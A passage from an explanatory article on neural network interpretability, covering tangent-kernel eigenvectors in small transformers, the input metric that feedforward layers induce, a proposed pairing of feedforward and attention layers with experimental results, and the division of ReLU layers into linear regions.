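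The third test, on a one-layer transformer, gives stronger evidence. This model uses only a few frequencies, which vary between training runs, so the symmetry of the data can't determine them. The main run used two frequencies, with four waves for each combination of the numbers. Lin calculated a separate kernel for each group of weights. For the feedforward layer's incoming and outgoing weights, the top five eigenvectors scored about 3.9 out of 4 for the waves of the separate numbers at the right frequencies. The next four eigenvectors for the outgoing weights matched the waves of the sum about equally well. The sharp drops in the eigenvalues didn't appear in every run.

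Lin leaves larger models to future work. The post mentions one result on realistic language models. Malladi and colleagues found in 2022 that regression with a pretrained model's tangent kernel tracked the results of fine-tuning on some language tasks. This supports using the kernel to predict further training but doesn't show that its eigenvectors are readable features. Like a probe's accuracy, Lin's matches don't show that the network uses the pattern.

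### The metric a layer induces

The tangent kernel uses derivatives with respect to the weights. Derivatives with respect to the input give a geometry instead. If $J$ is the layer's Jacobian at $x$, a small displacement $dx$ becomes $J\,dx$ at the output, with squared length

$$ds^2 = dx^{\top}J^{\top}GJ\,dx .$$

The matrix $G$ defines length at the output, and setting $G$ to the identity matrix gives ordinary length. The induced metric $J^{\top}GJ$ then measures how strongly the layer stretches each direction around $x$.

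The two-neuron layer from the three-token example shows how far the metric reaches. At $A=(1,0)$ both neurons are active, so with $G$ equal to the identity

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^{\top}J=\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Extending this metric to $B=(0,1)$ predicts a squared distance of 9 between the two outputs. The true value is 4, because the first neuron switches off on the way to $B$. The metric predicts the size of the response to small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

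Random layers have the same limitation. Cho and Saul prove that a ReLU layer with infinitely many random neurons induces a flat metric. With their scaling, the layer therefore preserves the length of every short step, but it doesn't preserve long straight-line distances, because the surface containing the activations bends. Two opposite unit vectors, for example, are 2 apart at the input but only 1.41 apart in the hidden activations.

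The induced length of a nonzero step can also be zero, which a proper metric doesn't allow. Around $B$, only the second neuron is active, and moving along $(1,-1)$ doesn't change the layer's output. The residual connection fixes this case. The next layer's input is $x+\text{FF}(x)$, whose Jacobian is the identity plus $J$, so a step along $(1,-1)$ keeps its full length.

### Pairing each feedforward layer with the next attention layer

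Candanedo uses the induced metric to explain why he groups each feedforward layer with the next attention layer. The feedforward layer changes the space that contains the token vectors, and attention then compares the tokens in that space.

Part of this is simple calculus. Let $F(x)=x+\text{FF}(x)$, and leave out normalization. The next attention layer's score from token $i$ to token $j$ is proportional to $F(x_i)^{\top}MF(x_j)$, where $M=W_QW_K^{\top}$. If small displacements $d_i$ and $d_j$ change both tokens, their joint effect on the score is proportional to

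$$d_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}MJ_j\,d_j ,$$

where $J_i$ and $J_j$ are the Jacobians of $F$ at the two tokens. The formula quantifies the feedforward layer's influence on later attention. A separate group, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian*, describes the same influence.

Candanedo's larger claim, that attention behaves like heat diffusing over a surface, needs more assumptions. He replaces $M$ with the positive semidefinite matrix $G=W_+W_+^{\top}$, where $W_+=(W_Q+W_K)/\sqrt2$, and gives the surface the metric $J^{\top}GJ$. The claim requires that attention depend only on distances measured with $G$, that the tokens sample a smooth surface densely enough, that the metric be positive along the surface, and that distant tokens not attract one another. Ordinary attention doesn't guarantee the last condition. The part of the score that Candanedo discards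 can connect distant tokens, and he accepts that no metric of this kind then describes everything attention does.

Most of the experiments test which parts of the attention score a model needs. Candanedo adapted a pretrained image generator to restricted scores and trained language models with about 200 million parameters from scratch. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Attention score | Image model (FID) | Language model (bits per byte) |
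|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.77 | 0.847 |
| Positive symmetric part, plus a directed part | 2.93 | 0.849 |
| Distances only | 8.12 | 0.862 |

The middle row shows that a model can do nearly as well when the symmetric part of the score is a proper kernel. But the geometric picture best fits the models in the bottom row, which performed worst. Under the middle restriction, a model with 1.9 billion parameters also lost much of its capacity for induction, an important ability. Its accuracy on an induction test fell from 83% to 47%, while its general loss rose by only about 1%. The language results come from single training runs.

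None of these experiments changes the feedforward layer, but one smaller test changes its position. Candanedo trained one-layer models to generate points on a rolled-up sheet, with the feedforward layer either before or after attention. All the models performed about equally well. With unrestricted attention, each token spread its attention over the equivalent of 56 tokens when the feedforward layer came first and 10 when it came second. The order influenced what attention learned, at least in that run, but the test doesn't show that the induced metric predicts the change. A direct test would alter a feedforward layer's output at one token and check whether the next layer's scores change as the formula predicts.

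### Dividing the input space into linear regions

A ReLU layer is exactly linear wherever the same neurons stay active. Each neuron has a boundary where its score is zero, and these boundaries cut the input space into flat-sided regions, or polytopes. The two-neuron layer has four of them. In their polytope lens, Black and colleagues use such regions, instead of single directions, as the units of explanation.

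| Active neurons | Output for $(x_1,x_2)$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| both | $(2x_1-x_2,\;x_1+x_2)$ | $A=(1,0)$ and $C=(1,1)$ |
| first only | $(2x_1-x_2,\;0)$ | $(0,-1)$ |
| second only | $(0,\;x_1+x_2)$ | $B=(0,1)$ |
| neither | $(0,\;0)$ | $(-1,0)$ |

The regions do predict the effects of interventions. If a change to the input stays inside a region, that region's formula gives the exact change in the output. On the straight line from $A$ to $B$, the formula for $A$'s region holds for the first two thirds of the way. After that, the first neuron is off, and at $B$ the same formula gives a first coordinate of $-1$ when the true value is 0.

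A layer with 2,048 neurons and 512 input dimensions, as in the original transformer, can have about $10^{498}$ regions, which is too many to list. An analyst has to group them instead, for example by counting how many neurons are in the same state, on or off, for two inputs. For random weights without biases, the expected share of such neurons is $1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. This is the simplest of Cho and Saul's arc-cosine kernels. Perpendicular inputs put half the neurons in the same state on average, so the baseline is again well above zero.

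This kernel describes similarity but is a poor guide to the size of an effect, because it counts a barely active neuron the same as one that dominates the output. Cho and Saul also show that it doesn't induce a metric of the $J^{\top}GJ$ kind. For a short step, the number of boundaries an input crosses is proportional to the step's length, so the squared distance grows with the length rather than its square. The output hardly changes at a crossing, because a neuron's activation is near zero when it switches on or off.

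Exact linear regions also require a piecewise linear activation function. A ReGLU layer has regions too, but it is quadratic within each one, as its interaction matrices showed. GELU and SwiGLU layers have no sharp boundaries, so dividing their input space into linear regions can only approximate what they compute.
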